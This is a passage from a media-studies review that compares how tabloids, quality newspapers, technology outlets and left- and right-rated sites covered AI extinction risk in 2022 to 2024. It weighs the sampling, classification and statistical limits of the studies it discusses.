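A Daily Mail feature from March 2023 asked whether AI could destroy humanity. Horváthová highlights its emotive vocabulary, such as "sinister", "monstrous" and "catastrophic". The feature described machines as if they already acted for themselves, accused AI systems of left-wing bias, and ended by suggesting that people should give up developing AI. At 2,040 words, it does not fit the usual picture of a short tabloid scare story.

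The Guardian article was an opinion piece by the novelist Stephen Marche, who called talk of human extinction "silly" and "a distraction". He argued that predictions of doom work as advertising for AI companies. In The Times, two Oxford professors offered six ways to contain AI and warned against too much regulation. The Independent's article was a short report on the extinction statement. It had two headlines, and Horváthová read it under the calmer one. A columnist for The Herald in Scotland mentioned the existential threat briefly and moved on to disinformation and the Scottish economy.

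The Mail and The Guardian contrast sharply, but Horváthová compares a Mail feature written to build suspense with a Guardian column written to argue a case. The contrast might have been reversed if she had picked a sceptical column from the Mail and a news report from The Guardian. Her five articles show a range of positions within the British press, but they cannot show what was typical of tabloids or quality newspapers.

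She found that the articles usually presented extinction by quoting somebody influential, such as Musk, Altman or Hinton, and then turned to another subject. They said little about how AI might cause a catastrophe. All the sources were men from wealthy Western countries, and few came from outside computer science, the AI industry or government. Only Marche really questioned the motives of the people giving the warnings. The articles also mentioned several people and institutions linked to effective altruism, a movement that has funded and promoted work on existential risk, but no article named the movement.

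Horváthová describes her politics as left-wing and says she began the project because she thought the news media paid too much attention to distant apocalypses. Another reader might object less to the newspapers' choice of sources, since people who build AI know a good deal about it. Both the Mail's feature and The Independent's report relied on a few famous men, so this reliance does not distinguish tabloids from quality newspapers.

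### How many articles each type of paper published

Horváthová's 196 articles also come closest to a count of AI doom stories by newspaper. She searched the LexisNexis database for terms for AI combined with words such as "existential risk", "extinction", "doomsday" and "superintelligence". The search returned 423 articles, and she removed the irrelevant ones. The table gives her figures for 11 national papers. The division into types follows the polling company YouGov, which groups the Mail, the Express, the Mirror and The Sun together as mid-market and tabloid papers. YouGov's list leaves out the Financial Times, counted here as a quality paper, and the Daily Star, counted here as a tabloid.

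| Quality newspaper | Articles | Tabloid | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Independent | 31 | Daily Mail | 32 |
| The Guardian | 30 | The Sun | 9 |
| The Times | 19 | Daily Star | 5 |
| The Telegraph | 14 | Daily Mirror | 1 |
| Financial Times | 12 | Daily Express | 1 |
| The i | 6 | | |
| **Total** | **112** | **Total** | **48** |

The Mail published more articles than any other paper, though only one more than The Independent, and accounted for two thirds of the tabloid total. The other four tabloids together published 16 articles in six months, about half as many as The Guardian. If the Financial Times is counted as a business paper, the quality total falls to 100, still more than double the tabloid total.

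Political leaning explains the differences in article counts no better than whether a paper is a tabloid or a quality newspaper. Among right-leaning papers, the Mail, a tabloid, published more than twice as many articles as The Telegraph. Among left-leaning papers, The Guardian published 30 and the Mirror, also a tabloid, published one.

These are counts of articles that mention existential risk, and most of the 196 do so only in passing. Horváthová also included articles about autonomous weapons, which need not threaten humanity as a whole. Her search terms did not include "wipe out" or "killer robots", so she may have missed some tabloid stories that used only those phrases.

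The database may be a larger problem. One Mirror article in six months is very low for a national daily, and the Mail's numbers are odd as well. Roe and Perkins found 33 Mail headlines about AI of any kind, while Horváthová found 32 Mail articles about existential risk alone in almost the same period. For The Telegraph, the same searches found 132 AI headlines and 14 existential risk articles. Horváthová's search terms could appear anywhere in an article, which explains some of the difference. But if nearly all of the Mail's AI coverage had been about existential risk, its share of danger headlines should have been very high, and instead it was the lowest of the six named papers.

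Roe and Perkins more likely missed much of what the Mail published. One reason may be that their search terms included "AI" but not "A.I.", the spelling in the Mail's headline on 31 May. Nerlich, Horváthová, and Roe and Perkins all used LexisNexis databases, so a tabloid story missing from those databases would probably be missing from all three sets of results. The larger sample that Allaham and colleagues collected for 2022 to 2024 does not make up for any missing tabloid stories, because The Guardian, The Telegraph, The Independent and The Times supplied 72% of its British articles about AI harms.

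The Mail and the Star both published very alarming headlines, so the belief that tabloids carried the doom story is partly right about wording, but The Independent and The Times published such headlines too. The quality newspapers published more of these stories in the available count, which is too incomplete to show that tabloids published fewer overall. Horváthová also did not count each paper's total AI stories, so The Sun's nine articles could be a small or large part of its AI coverage.

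## Quality newspapers and the technology press after ChatGPT

After ChatGPT's release, popular news sites wrote more about warnings and risks from AI, while articles in technology outlets became both more positive and more negative. Neither finding shows which kind of outlet paid more attention to extinction. Horváthová counted extinction stories in British newspapers, but the main study of technology outlets did not count them, and the studies of quality newspapers mostly describe themes. The evidence on why some outlets cover AI more favourably than others is better, though it comes from the year before ChatGPT.

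### Quality newspapers before and after the release

Vicsek et al. coded 208 articles about AI that The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. About 9% mentioned unforeseen risks or a "run-away train", which is closer to loss of control, and more than half mentioned AI's technical shortcomings. The word "superintelligence" hardly appeared, and writers who used such terms were usually criticising hype.

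The coders also recorded whether each article gave more weight to AI's costs or to its benefits.

| Newspaper | Articles | Mainly costs | Neither dominant | Mainly benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post | 48 | 50% | 21% | 29% |
| The New York Times | 60 | 43% | 18% | 38% |
| The Wall Street Journal | 100 | 27% | 15% | 58% |

As in Yi and colleagues' study, either its business focus or its politics could explain The Wall Street Journal's position. Its favourable coverage was mostly about what AI could already do rather than grand claims about the future, and several of its articles attacked hype. The Washington Post published the most articles containing hype, but also more statements about extreme harm. One of its writers worried that "we might finally have spawned something we cannot govern". Such language made up very little of the coverage, even in the Post.

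João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen studied The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil. They covered a longer period, from June 2020 to September 2023, which includes the months after the extinction statement. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, a summary of their journal article, the coverage was more critical and uncertain than the usual complaint about AI hype suggests. Reporters were fascinated by ChatGPT, but they also described power struggles among governments, companies, experts and citizens. The researchers call this a "mediated technological drama", in which journalists become actors in the story they are reporting.

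Writers at all three newspapers commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, which the researchers read as expressing existential fear. That reading is reasonable, but a writer might also mention nuclear weapons to argue for international inspections, without suggesting that AI could kill everyone. The summary gives no counts, so it is unclear how often the comparison appeared or whether it was already common before the extinction statement included it in May 2023.

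The newspapers' coverage had less hype, but it was not hostile to AI companies. Magalhães and Smit found that it repeatedly assumed AI's impact was unavoidable, even if its course was uncertain. Magalhães argues that this assumption served the interests of large technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance to how companies develop and release AI. A newspaper can take the risk of extinction seriously and still treat more powerful AI as inevitable, with only its consequences uncertain. The pause letter directly challenged this assumption by asking laboratories to stop.

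Two further studies suggest that quality newspapers became more interested in AI's effects on society. According to Paluch, Hendrickx and Van Coppenolle (2026) found that ChatGPT's launch coincided with a notable shift in how much quality news outlets wrote about generative AI, and that frames beyond the technology, such as regulation, public consequences and the implications for journalism, became more prominent. Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, found that The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal most often discussed generative AI's effects on society and the economy. Extinction coverage could be classified under regulation or social effects, so these findings don't show how much of it there was.

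### Warnings on popular news sites

The most detailed comparison of coverage before and after ChatGPT uses only free websites. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, from six months before the release to six months after it. The sites include the BBC, The Guardian, CNN and Fox News, tabloids such as the Daily Mail and The Sun, the business title Forbes, and five Indian sites. The researchers excluded sites that required a subscription, including The New York Times and The Washington Post, and the list has no specialist technology outlet.

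The study used software to label 49,120 sentences about AI with semantic frames, which are standard descriptions of situations. The verb "warn", for example, indicates a warning, which has a speaker and a topic. Each semantic frame describes part of a sentence, so it is much narrower than a news frame, which describes the angle of a whole story.

The average number of articles rose from 132 a month before ChatGPT's release to 842 a month after it. The share with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Warnings tripled as a share of all frames, as journalists wrote more about people who warned of danger, and words for risk also became more common. But the shares for catastrophe, destruction and killing did not change significantly.

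Two coders then read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. The table shows some of their results, with the first coder's count listed first.

| Sentences out of 200 | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a source of danger (all kinds) | 70 / 62 | 128 / 135 |
| Existential risk | 23 / 21 | 33 / 35 |
| Broad or unspecified danger | 26 / 32 | 56 / 61 |
| Crime and cheating | 9 / 4 | 17 / 16 |
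| Jobs | 6 / 5 | 11 / 16 |

The share of danger-related sentences that concerned existential risk rose from about 11% to about 17%. With samples this small, the first coder's increase could easily be due to chance, and the second coder's is on the edge of statistical significance. Other dangers grew faster, so among the sentences that presented AI as a source of danger, the proportion about existential risk fell from about a third to about a quarter. Some of the unspecified warnings may have concerned extinction, but a coder cannot tell from a phrase such as "the dangers of AI".

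The proportion of articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence also stayed at about 1.9%, with 15 articles before the release and 100 after it. Even so, regular news readers would have come across many more warnings of extinction than before. The total number of danger-related frames rose more than ninefold, mostly because the sites published much more about AI.

Ryazanov and colleagues break down their article counts by outlet but not their figures on danger, so they cannot show whether The Guardian differed from The Sun in covering it. The mix of outlets also changed after ChatGPT. Only about 1% of Fox News's articles in the sample came from before its release, and coverage on the Indian sites grew about tenfold. If the sites that took up the subject late wrote more about danger, the average would have risen even if no outlet had changed its approach. The sample ends on 31 May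 2023, one day after the extinction statement, so it misses nearly all of the coverage that followed.

### Technology outlets from 2022 to 2024

Jain and Ranganathan (2025), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media*, studied 22,230 articles published from 2006 to July 2024 by ten technology outlets, including Wired, TechCrunch, The Verge, CNET and IEEE Spectrum. Of these, 8,555 appeared after ChatGPT's release. The researchers took the articles from each outlet's own AI section, which avoids stories that mention AI only in passing but could miss a story about extinction if an editor had filed it under politics or opinion.

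A language model trained on tweets estimated how positive, neutral and negative each passage was, as proportions adding up to 100%, and the researchers averaged the results for each article. Sentiment was generally more positive than negative. Between 2022 and 2024, the positive and negative proportions both rose, so the neutral proportion must have fallen.

Jain and Ranganathan suggest that this indicates growing emotional polarisation. It does not show that technology outlets had split into optimists and pessimists, because a single article that praises a new chatbot and then describes a lawsuit against its maker could increase both the positive and negative proportions. The average article went from 67% positive in April 2024 to more than half negative by July, so the apparent trend depends a good deal on the months at which it starts and ends.

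The technology outlets differed enough that one or two titles are a poor guide to the technology press as a whole. TechCrunch and Hackaday had large proportions of positive sentiment, while Gizmodo was more negative than positive. Gizmodo had been the most positive outlet in Nguyen and Hekman's earlier study. It may have become more critical since then, or the studies' different methods may explain the reversal.

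The researchers identified the articles' subjects with a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to appear together. A person then names each group. The program produced 14 topics for the period after ChatGPT. Business and investment was the most frequent, and governance and regulation had also become prominent. A topic the researchers called "future/philosophy", which the program had found in articles from before 2016, no longer appeared.

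Jain and Ranganathan do not report existential risk as a topic, and they note that the control of AI did not emerge as one either. This is only weak evidence that technology outlets ignored the subject. A topic model with only 14 groups will tend to miss a subject that appears in 1% or 2% of articles. It would probably group a story about a company head asking politicians to prevent extinction with stories about regulation, because they would share most of their words. The researchers suggest that the growth of the regulation topic may reflect growing discussion of how to control AI.

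### Sources, product news and specialist reporters

One explanation for favourable coverage is that reporters rely on people who make or sell AI. Nielsen makes this argument about AI news in general, and Vicsek et al. tested it on the three American newspapers. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product being described, 71% emphasised benefits, compared with 46% of those that also quoted others and 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake. University researchers describing their own systems counted as having a stake.

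Sources explain only part of the difference between newspapers. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% in The New York Times still emphasised costs, compared with 7% in The Wall Street Journal. The journalists who emphasised costs in these articles had added criticism of their own. The percentages rest on only 52 articles across all three newspapers, but they suggest that two reporters can interview similar people and write quite different stories. A story's angle can also influence the choice of sources, since a reporter who already plans a critical story will look for critics to quote.

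Vicsek's articles date from before the extinction statement, so it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for extinction. Once company heads were warning of extinction themselves, heavy reliance on industry sources could make coverage more favourable overall and also lead to more extinction stories.

In Vicsek's sample, 63% of the articles that quoted politicians or government sources emphasised costs, about twice the share among articles that quoted people from companies. Ryazanov and colleagues found that references to people in leadership positions, including executives and lawmakers, became more common after ChatGPT. More political coverage might explain part of the rise in warnings, but they did not test this.

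A second explanation is that technology outlets report mainly on new products and the companies behind them, subjects that tend to produce favourable articles. The Constructive Institute found a similar tendency in Danish reporting on AI in companies, where 47% of 498 articles were positive. The prominence of business and investment in Jain and Ranganathan's data is consistent with this explanation. Testing it would require comparing stories on the same subject, such as how Wired and The New York Times each reported the release of GPT-4, and none of these studies did so.

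The effect of specialist reporters is harder to predict. A few journalists write a large share of AI news. Ryazanov and colleagues point out that Cade Metz alone wrote more than 200 of the articles in Nguyen and Hekman's sample. A specialist has more time to learn the arguments about extinction and is more likely to know the researchers who make them. But specialists depend on AI companies for interviews and early access to products, which may make them slower to criticise. The studies discussed here did not separate specialists from other journalists, but researchers could do so within a single newspaper by comparing the technology desk's stories on the extinction statement with those of political reporters.

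Jain and Ranganathan suggest, more simply, that technology sites are positive about AI because of who reads them. They treat this explanation as intuitive and do not test it.

### The missing comparison

No study has coded technology outlets and general newspapers for extinction risk over the same weeks. Kessler, Ponniah and colleagues (2025) have the closest design, in *Thirteen Ways of Looking at an Algorithm*. They gathered 3,770 articles published from November 2022 to October 2023 in outlets that include The New York Times, Wired, the technology blog Techdirt and the film magazine Variety, partly to ask how mainstream and trade outlets differ. But they chose articles about the creative industries, and their five frames (intellectual property, labour, the use of information, surveillance and climate) do not include extinction risk. They were still coding when they presented the project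 in October 2025. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (2025) covers quality newspapers and tabloids in Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States, but not the technology press.

A suitable period would run from the pause letter in March 2023 to a week or two after the extinction statement. Coders would need to separate stories about extinction from those that mention it once, and to count all of each outlet's AI stories. If they also noted who each story quoted, what prompted it and whether its author was a specialist, they could test the explanations above directly on extinction coverage. Jain and Ranganathan have published a dataset covering those weeks at ten technology outlets, so the main task would be to collect a matching set from general newspapers.

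## Which side wrote more about extinction, 2022 to 2024

In two studies by Allaham and colleagues, right-rated outlets appear to have devoted a slightly larger share of their stories about AI harms to extinction than left-rated outlets did. The January 2025 study covers 27 countries and has a separate category for existential risk, but it misclassified many articles. The July 2025 study covers six countries and classified articles more accurately, but it put extinction in the same category as unreliable software. Neither study shows whether politics explains the difference, because the right-rated and left-rated groups contain different types of outlet.

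### Existential risk in 27 countries

The January study covered 16,312 articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that reported at least one negative effect of AI. Existential risk appeared in 7.24% of them (about 1,180). The share was higher in right-rated outlets (9.1%) than in left-rated ones (6.8%).

Whether a gap of 2.3 percentage points could be due to chance depends on how many articles each side supplied. For shares *p₁* and *p₂* in groups of *n₁* and *n₂* articles, the usual 95% interval for the gap is:

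*(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]*

The US groups in the July study indicate the rough scale, since the two studies share much of their data. The groups are based on ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which has two categories on each side of the centre.

| Group sizes borrowed from the July study | Right | Left | 95% interval for the gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlets rated Right and Left only | 463 | 978 | −0.8 to 5.4 |
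| Right-Center and Left-Center added | 2,267 | 5,241 | 0.9 to 3.7 |

The interval includes zero for the smaller groups, so chance alone could explain the gap, but it excludes zero for the larger ones. Even the wider interval is probably too narrow, because the formula assumes the articles are independent. Articles from one outlet share editors and often writers, and an editor who likes stories about doom will publish several.

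Left-rated outlets may still have published more extinction stories in total. A 9.1% share of 463 right-rated articles would be about 42 stories, and a 6.8% share of 978 left-rated articles would be about 67.

Geography could also explain some of the gap. In the July study, the category that includes extinction appeared in 20.1% of US harm articles and 14.4% of Australian ones. If the right-rated outlets in the 27-country sample were more often American than the left-rated ones, a difference between countries would look like a difference between political sides. Comparing left and right within each country would avoid this problem but leave some very small groups.

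### Errors in sorting the articles

The January study's classifier, the software that assigned harms to categories, had a macro F1 score of 0.60. F1 combines two rates. Precision is the proportion of items placed in a category that belong there, and recall is the proportion of items belonging there that the software finds. With *P* for precision and *R* for recall:

*F1 = 2PR / (P + R)*

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all categories, so the score for existential risk alone could be higher or lower than 0.60. If precision and recall for that category were both 60%, the software would have wrongly included about 470 of the 1,180 articles and missed about as many that it should have included. The overall share of 7.24% could still be nearly right, because the two errors would roughly cancel out.

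If the software's errors affected both sides equally, right-rated outlets would probably still be ahead. Different error rates on each side could erase the gap. For every 1,000 harm articles, the software flagged existential risk in 91 from right-rated outlets and 68 from left-rated ones. If 60% of the flags were correct for right-rated outlets and 80% for left-rated ones, the correct counts would be about 55 and 54. These percentages are invented, but such a difference is possible. Political commentary often uses apocalyptic language, and the software could misclassify a column about chatbots destroying the republic as one about human extinction.

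A prompt printed in the July study's appendix adds to the doubt. According to the study's text, OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted harms using the subcategories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications of AI risks. The printed prompt instead lists 32 other categories, including "existential threats". The definition beside that label concerns unequal access to AI, fairness, accountability and transparency. This looks like a copying error, because the definition of "ethical impact" just above it is nearly identical.

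The printed list fits the January study better, since only that study had an existential category. If the researchers used this prompt in January with the same error, they gave GPT-4o a label about extinction with a definition about unfairness. GPT-4o may have followed the label and sorted most stories sensibly, but it could also have counted some stories about inequality or discrimination as existential, and both sides published many stories on those topics. Re-running the classification with a corrected definition would show whether the error mattered.

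### Right-rated outlets in Oceania

In the January study, existential risk appeared in 23.1% of harm articles from right-rated outlets in Oceania, more than twice the figure for right-rated outlets overall. This is the study's most striking regional figure but also its least reliable, because it may come from as few as 13 articles. That is the smallest group that could produce both this share and the 61.5% reported for another risk in the same group, with three articles mentioning existential risk and eight mentioning the other. A group of 26 or 39 would also fit, but six or nine articles on existential risk would not be much stronger evidence.

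If the group did have 13 articles, one fewer about extinction would have lowered the share to 15.4%, and one more would have raised it to 30.8%. A single column reprinted in three newspapers could have produced the whole result. The 95% Wilson interval, which suits small samples, runs from about 8% to 50%. That range includes the overall figure of 9.1%, so there is no good evidence that right-rated outlets in Oceania differed from those elsewhere.

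Paywalls may be one reason for the small group. The researchers could use only articles their software could download, and The Australian, the country's main right-leaning national newspaper, charges for most of its articles. The largest Australian sources in the July study were The Sydney Morning Herald, the public broadcaster ABC and The Age.

### Other AI risks in US outlets

For the July study, Allaham and colleagues searched GDELT, a database of online news from around the world, for 40 terms such as "chatbot", "deepfake" and "facial recognition". GPT-4o picked out articles that described an effect of AI, summarised each negative effect in a sentence and sorted the summaries into seven broad risks. The researchers checked the sorting against 300 summaries they had labelled by hand and got a macro F1 of 0.90. Broad categories are easier to tell apart than narrow ones, which may explain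 much of the improvement on the January score.

An article counted under a risk if at least one of its summaries fell under that risk. The 7,983 US articles had about three summaries each, so a long story about job losses with one sentence on extinction could count under both risks.

Left-rated and right-rated outlets differed most over discrimination and socioeconomic harm. The last column below is calculated from the US totals and covers the three groups between Left and Right.

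| Risk | Left | Right | Groups in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by malicious actors | 36.2% | 43.1% | about 30% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 24.9% | 36.1% | about 18% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% | about 38% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% | about 19% |

Outlets at both ends of the political range wrote more about misuse and discrimination than those in the middle. This suggests that strongly partisan outlets on both sides were drawn to stories with a villain or a victim.

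Right-rated outlets had the higher figure for discrimination, which is surprising because in the earlier British and American findings, discrimination and social bias were mainly concerns of left-leaning outlets. But the two sides wrote about discrimination against different groups. Right-rated outlets covered Google's Gemini drawing America's founding fathers as people of colour, and the possibility that ChatGPT had learned a bias against conservatives from Wikipedia. Fox News made the same complaint about "woke AI". Left-rated outlets covered mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and a woman who was eight months pregnant when police wrongly arrested her after facial recognition software matched her face to a carjacking suspect.

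Allaham and colleagues interpret such differences as signs of polarisation and an "emerging politicization" of AI risks. Their evidence supports this for misuse, discrimination and misinformation, where they found politicised language, but they found none in the category that includes extinction. In their US sample, right-rated outlets may have mentioned extinction more often without turning it into a dispute between parties.

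### Extinction and unreliable software in one category

In the July study, the category closest to existential risk is "AI system safety, failures and limitations". It appeared in 1,604 US articles, or 20.1%. That is more than the roughly 1,180 articles on existential risk from all 27 countries in the January study, so much of the category must be about something else.

The category brings together several subjects from the MIT repository:

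- AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes
- AI with capabilities that could cause mass harm
- AI that is unreliable or lacks the ability to do its job
- AI whose decisions nobody can explain
- the welfare and rights of AI systems that might have feelings

A report on an AI takeover and a report on a chatbot that gets sums wrong both count toward an outlet's score. Combining them makes sense for a catalogue of technical problems, but an outlet could score high without mentioning human extinction.

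The AI safety category also leaves out some catastrophic risks. The repository puts the use of AI to develop biological weapons under misuse, and people gradually handing decisions to machines under human-computer interaction. A race between AI developers that leads them to release unsafe systems falls under socioeconomic harm. GPT-4o assigned each summary to only one category, so a story about terrorists using AI to start a pandemic would probably have counted as misuse rather than AI safety.

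Within the safety category, Allaham and colleagues noticed that right-rated outlets concentrated on dangerous capabilities, including the prospect of AI "annihilat[ing] humankind" or causing a loss of control over civilisation. Left-rated outlets concentrated on weak and unreliable systems, for example on how ChatGPT depended on "crude guardrails that can be easily broken".

This agrees with the January finding that right-rated outlets gave more weight to existential risk, but the two studies share data, so it is not independent confirmation. The researchers give a few examples but no count of extinction stories on each side. The quoted phrases probably come from the GPT-4o summaries that the researchers sorted, so the wording may not be the journalists' own.

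Mentions of AI safety as a whole seem only weakly linked to an outlet's politics. The share of articles mentioning it differed across the five political groups by more than chance would likely produce (chi-square = 16.56, p = 0.002). But dividing the chi-square statistic by the number of articles shows that an outlet's political group accounted for about 0.2% of the variation in whether an article mentioned AI safety, compared with 1.5% for discrimination. Of the seven risks, only misinformation had a weaker link with politics.

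The test also does not show which groups differed. Its result and the group sizes imply that outlets rated Left and those rated Right differed by at most about nine points in this category, in either direction. Such a broad category could hide a gap in extinction stories, particularly if left-rated outlets ran fewer warnings about takeover but more stories about faulty chatbots.

### Which outlets make up each group

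The US groups consist of very different outlets. The group totals below are based on the published percentages, so they are approximate.

| Rating | Articles | Three largest sources | Their share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 978 | Mashable (347), Slate (120), Vox (100) | 58% |
| Left-Center | 4,263 | Business Insider (523), The Washington Post (503), CNBC (458) | 35% |
| Least Biased | 463 | Benzinga (248), Channel NewsAsia (123), UPI (53) | 92% |
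| Right-Center | 1,804 | Forbes (836), Fortune (593), Fox Business (248) | 93% |
| Right | 463 | Hot Air (130), NewsBusters (116), Daily Caller (108) | 76% |

The Right-Center group is almost entirely business media. Its other two main sources, Observer and the libertarian magazine Reason, supplied 120 articles between them, and all remaining outlets together supplied fewer than a dozen. The Wall Street Journal and the New York Post, which are important in Yi and colleagues' conservative-leaning group, can therefore hardly have affected the Right-Center results. Business titles are also prominent in other groups. Business Insider and CNBC were two of the three largest sources in Left-Center, and the financial news site Benzinga supplied more than half of the Least Biased group. These three, together with Forbes, Fortune and Fox Business, published 36% of all the US articles.

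The group rated Right consists mainly of political commentary sites. Hot Air, NewsBusters, the Daily Caller, RedState and The Patriot Post supplied about 93% of its articles. Fox News's website was not one of the five largest sources, so it supplied at most 26 articles, the number from the fifth-largest, The Patriot Post. The group's results therefore describe a few conservative websites much better than they describe the media most American conservatives see.

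Mashable, which covers technology and digital culture, supplied more than a third of the articles in the Left group. A site like that has reason to test new chatbots and report how easily their guardrails fail, while a political commentary site is more likely to respond to a famous person's warning about the end of humanity. The left's emphasis on weak guardrails and the right's on annihilation might therefore largely reflect the difference between technology journalism and political commentary.

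One outlet can also have a large effect. NewsBusters, which campaigns against what it sees as liberal bias in the media, published a quarter of the articles in the Right group. Complaints that AI models favour The Washington Post, NPR and PBS are close to its usual subject. About 167 articles in the group mentioned discrimination or toxicity. If NewsBusters published 80 of them, the share among the other right-rated outlets would be 25%, the same as on the left, and NewsBusters would account for the entire 11-point gap.

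One outlet could even more easily create a gap in extinction coverage. In a group of 463 articles, a gap of 2.3 percentage points is about 11 articles over almost three years, which a single columnist could write.

### How the grouping changes the result

Socioeconomic harm includes job losses, inequality, competition between companies and environmental damage. Its share was 36.7% in outlets rated Left, 37.7% in Left-Center, 35.1% in Least Biased, 40.2% in Right-Center and 25.7% in Right. The largest difference was between the two groups on the right, so the comparison between left and right depends heavily on which outlets count as right-leaning.

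When the groups on each side are combined according to their size, the left and right give almost equal attention to the economic effects of AI, at 37.5% and 37.2%. Comparing only the Left and Right groups produces a gap of 11 points, which makes conservatives seem to neglect the subject. The gap almost disappears in the combined figures because Forbes, Fortune and Fox Business outnumber the commentary sites. Readers of business media expect stories about jobs, companies and competition, so those titles probably published them for reasons unrelated to their political ratings.

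The Left and Right groups alone suit a study of strongly partisan websites, and the combined group suits a study of everything to the right of centre. But the combined figure reflects business magazines more than conservatism, so it isn't good evidence that the right in general cares about job losses.

Outlets classed as right-leaning may write about extinction for different reasons. A business magazine might report an AI company head's warning because the company is important to investors, while a conservative blog might use the same warning to criticise Silicon Valley or argue against regulation. Adding these stories together would give a right-leaning total with no single political meaning.

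Comparing outlets of the same type would better separate the effect of politics from that of outlet type. Forbes and Business Insider are business titles on different sides of the political centre, and Slate and Hot Air both publish a lot of political commentary. If the right-leaning title in each pair gave more space to extinction, politics would become a more likely explanation. Researchers could also remove one outlet at a time and check whether the result held. The sample already contains hundreds of articles from some of these outlets, though the commentary sites would have few extinction stories.

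### Articles the researchers could not download

The search found 178,172 web addresses from suitable news sites, but Allaham and colleagues could download only 17.5% of the articles. The rest were no longer online or were behind a paywall or sign-up page.

Most of the articles are missing from the sample. It gives free websites more weight than a full record of published news would, because paywalls are more common at quality newspapers and business titles than at commentary sites. The New York Times supplied only 366 US harm articles, fewer than Wired and only slightly more than Mashable. The Economist supplied 26, the same number as The Patriot Post.

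The missing articles could make the measured extinction gap either too large or too small. The left's true share is higher than the sample suggests if The New York Times published many long articles about existential risk that the researchers could not download, but lower if its missing articles were mostly about copyright and jobs. The missing Wall Street Journal articles create the same uncertainty about the right's share.

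The dates of the surviving articles also matter, because extinction was in the news much more after the statements of spring 2023 than in early 2022. One side's share would be too high if more of its older articles had disappeared from the web, or if its outlets had started covering AI late, as Fox News did in Ryazanov and colleagues' sample. Comparing the two sides month by month would fix this.

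The search terms are a smaller concern. The researchers took most of them from frequent phrases in New York Times articles, and the list includes that newspaper's spelling, "A.I.", but not "AI" on its own. Most news stories also use "artificial intelligence" or another term on the list, but a short blog post might not. If the search missed such posts, it would undercount coverage on commentary sites more than in newspapers.

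### Harm stories as the total

Both studies measure extinction coverage as a share of harm stories, so a gap can appear between two sides that treat extinction identically. Suppose, with invented figures, that a left-leaning and a right-leaning outlet each publish 1,000 AI stories, 30 of which mention extinction. If one outlet publishes more harm stories than the other, extinction will make up a smaller share of its total.

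| Invented example | Left-leaning outlet | Right-leaning outlet |
|---|---|---|
| AI stories | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stories that report a harm | 441 | 330 |
| Stories that mention extinction | 30 | 30 |
| Extinction share of harm stories | 6.8% | 9.1% |
| Extinction share of AI stories | 3% | 3% |

Two outlets could have exactly the shares of harm stories found in the January study and still give extinction the same share of their AI coverage, differing only in that the left-leaning one reports more harms of other kinds. This is a realistic possibility, because Dolan reported that liberal-leaning outlets had a more negative tone about AI than conservative-leaning ones before ChatGPT.

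Using all AI news as the total could also widen the gap instead of removing it. Conservative commentary sites may write about AI mainly when they have a complaint, while Mashable also reviews products and reports on new features. If so, a larger proportion of the right-rated articles would report a harm. The effect on the gap depends on how many AI stories that report no harm each group published. Researchers could settle this with the articles they already have by dividing each group's extinction stories by all of its AI articles.

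GPT-4o's filter also affects the total. The researchers read 300 random articles and found an effect of AI, good or bad, in 77% of them. GPT-4o flagged one in 67% of the full sample. Some of that difference may be chance, but it suggests that GPT-4o flagged effects less readily than the researchers did. If it missed effects more often in one kind of article, such as opinion columns, it would have changed the totals for commentary sites more than those for newspapers.

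### Too few right-rated articles to test divergence

The US group rated Right is too small for a comparison by date to show reliably whether the two sides moved apart after 2023. Its 463 articles cover 34 months, or fewer than 14 a month. If 9.1% of them mentioned existential risk, there would be about 42 such articles, slightly more than one a month. If those were spread evenly over the period, about 14 would have appeared before ChatGPT's release, but the true number is probably lower because the subject was less prominent then.

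In such a small group, a rise or fall of five articles could look like a change in views. Adding Right-Center outlets would provide enough articles for a more reliable comparison, but it would mainly compare Forbes and Fortune over time. A sound test would need many more articles from the large conservative outlets that are nearly absent here, including Fox News's website, The Wall Street Journal and the New York Post.

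## Whether tone split along political lines after ChatGPT

Allaham and colleagues collected 463 articles from US outlets rated Right, which is too few to show a change over time. Paluch's master's thesis in psychology at the University of Vienna measures tone in a much larger sample of 14,752 US articles about AI, published by 14 outlets between January 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 7,140 come from right-leaning outlets. Over those seven years, tone became slightly more negative, at about the same rate on the left, in the centre and on the right. In the month after ChatGPT's release, tone seemed to move in opposite directions on the left and right, but that result is fragile. Both findings concern AI news in general, and neither shows what happened after the public warnings of 2023.

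### Measuring tone and talk of the future

Paluch searched the ProQuest database for news and magazine articles containing the exact phrase "artificial intelligence" and excluded opinion pieces. Paluch then grouped the outlets by their AllSides ratings, counting Lean Left as left and Lean Right as right. The left group has 4,094 articles and the centrist group has 3,518. Each outlet keeps the same label for the whole period, which is necessary for testing divergence.

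The tone score comes from Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), the word-counting program Yi and colleagues used for their earlier comparison. A higher score again means a more positive tone.

The other measure, which Paluch calls foresight, covers only language about the future. A dictionary lists hopeful and threatening future words, and the program works out what percentage of an article's words fall into each category. Each percentage then becomes a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the article is above or below the average. The index is the difference:

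*foresight = z(hopeful future words) − z(threatening future words)*

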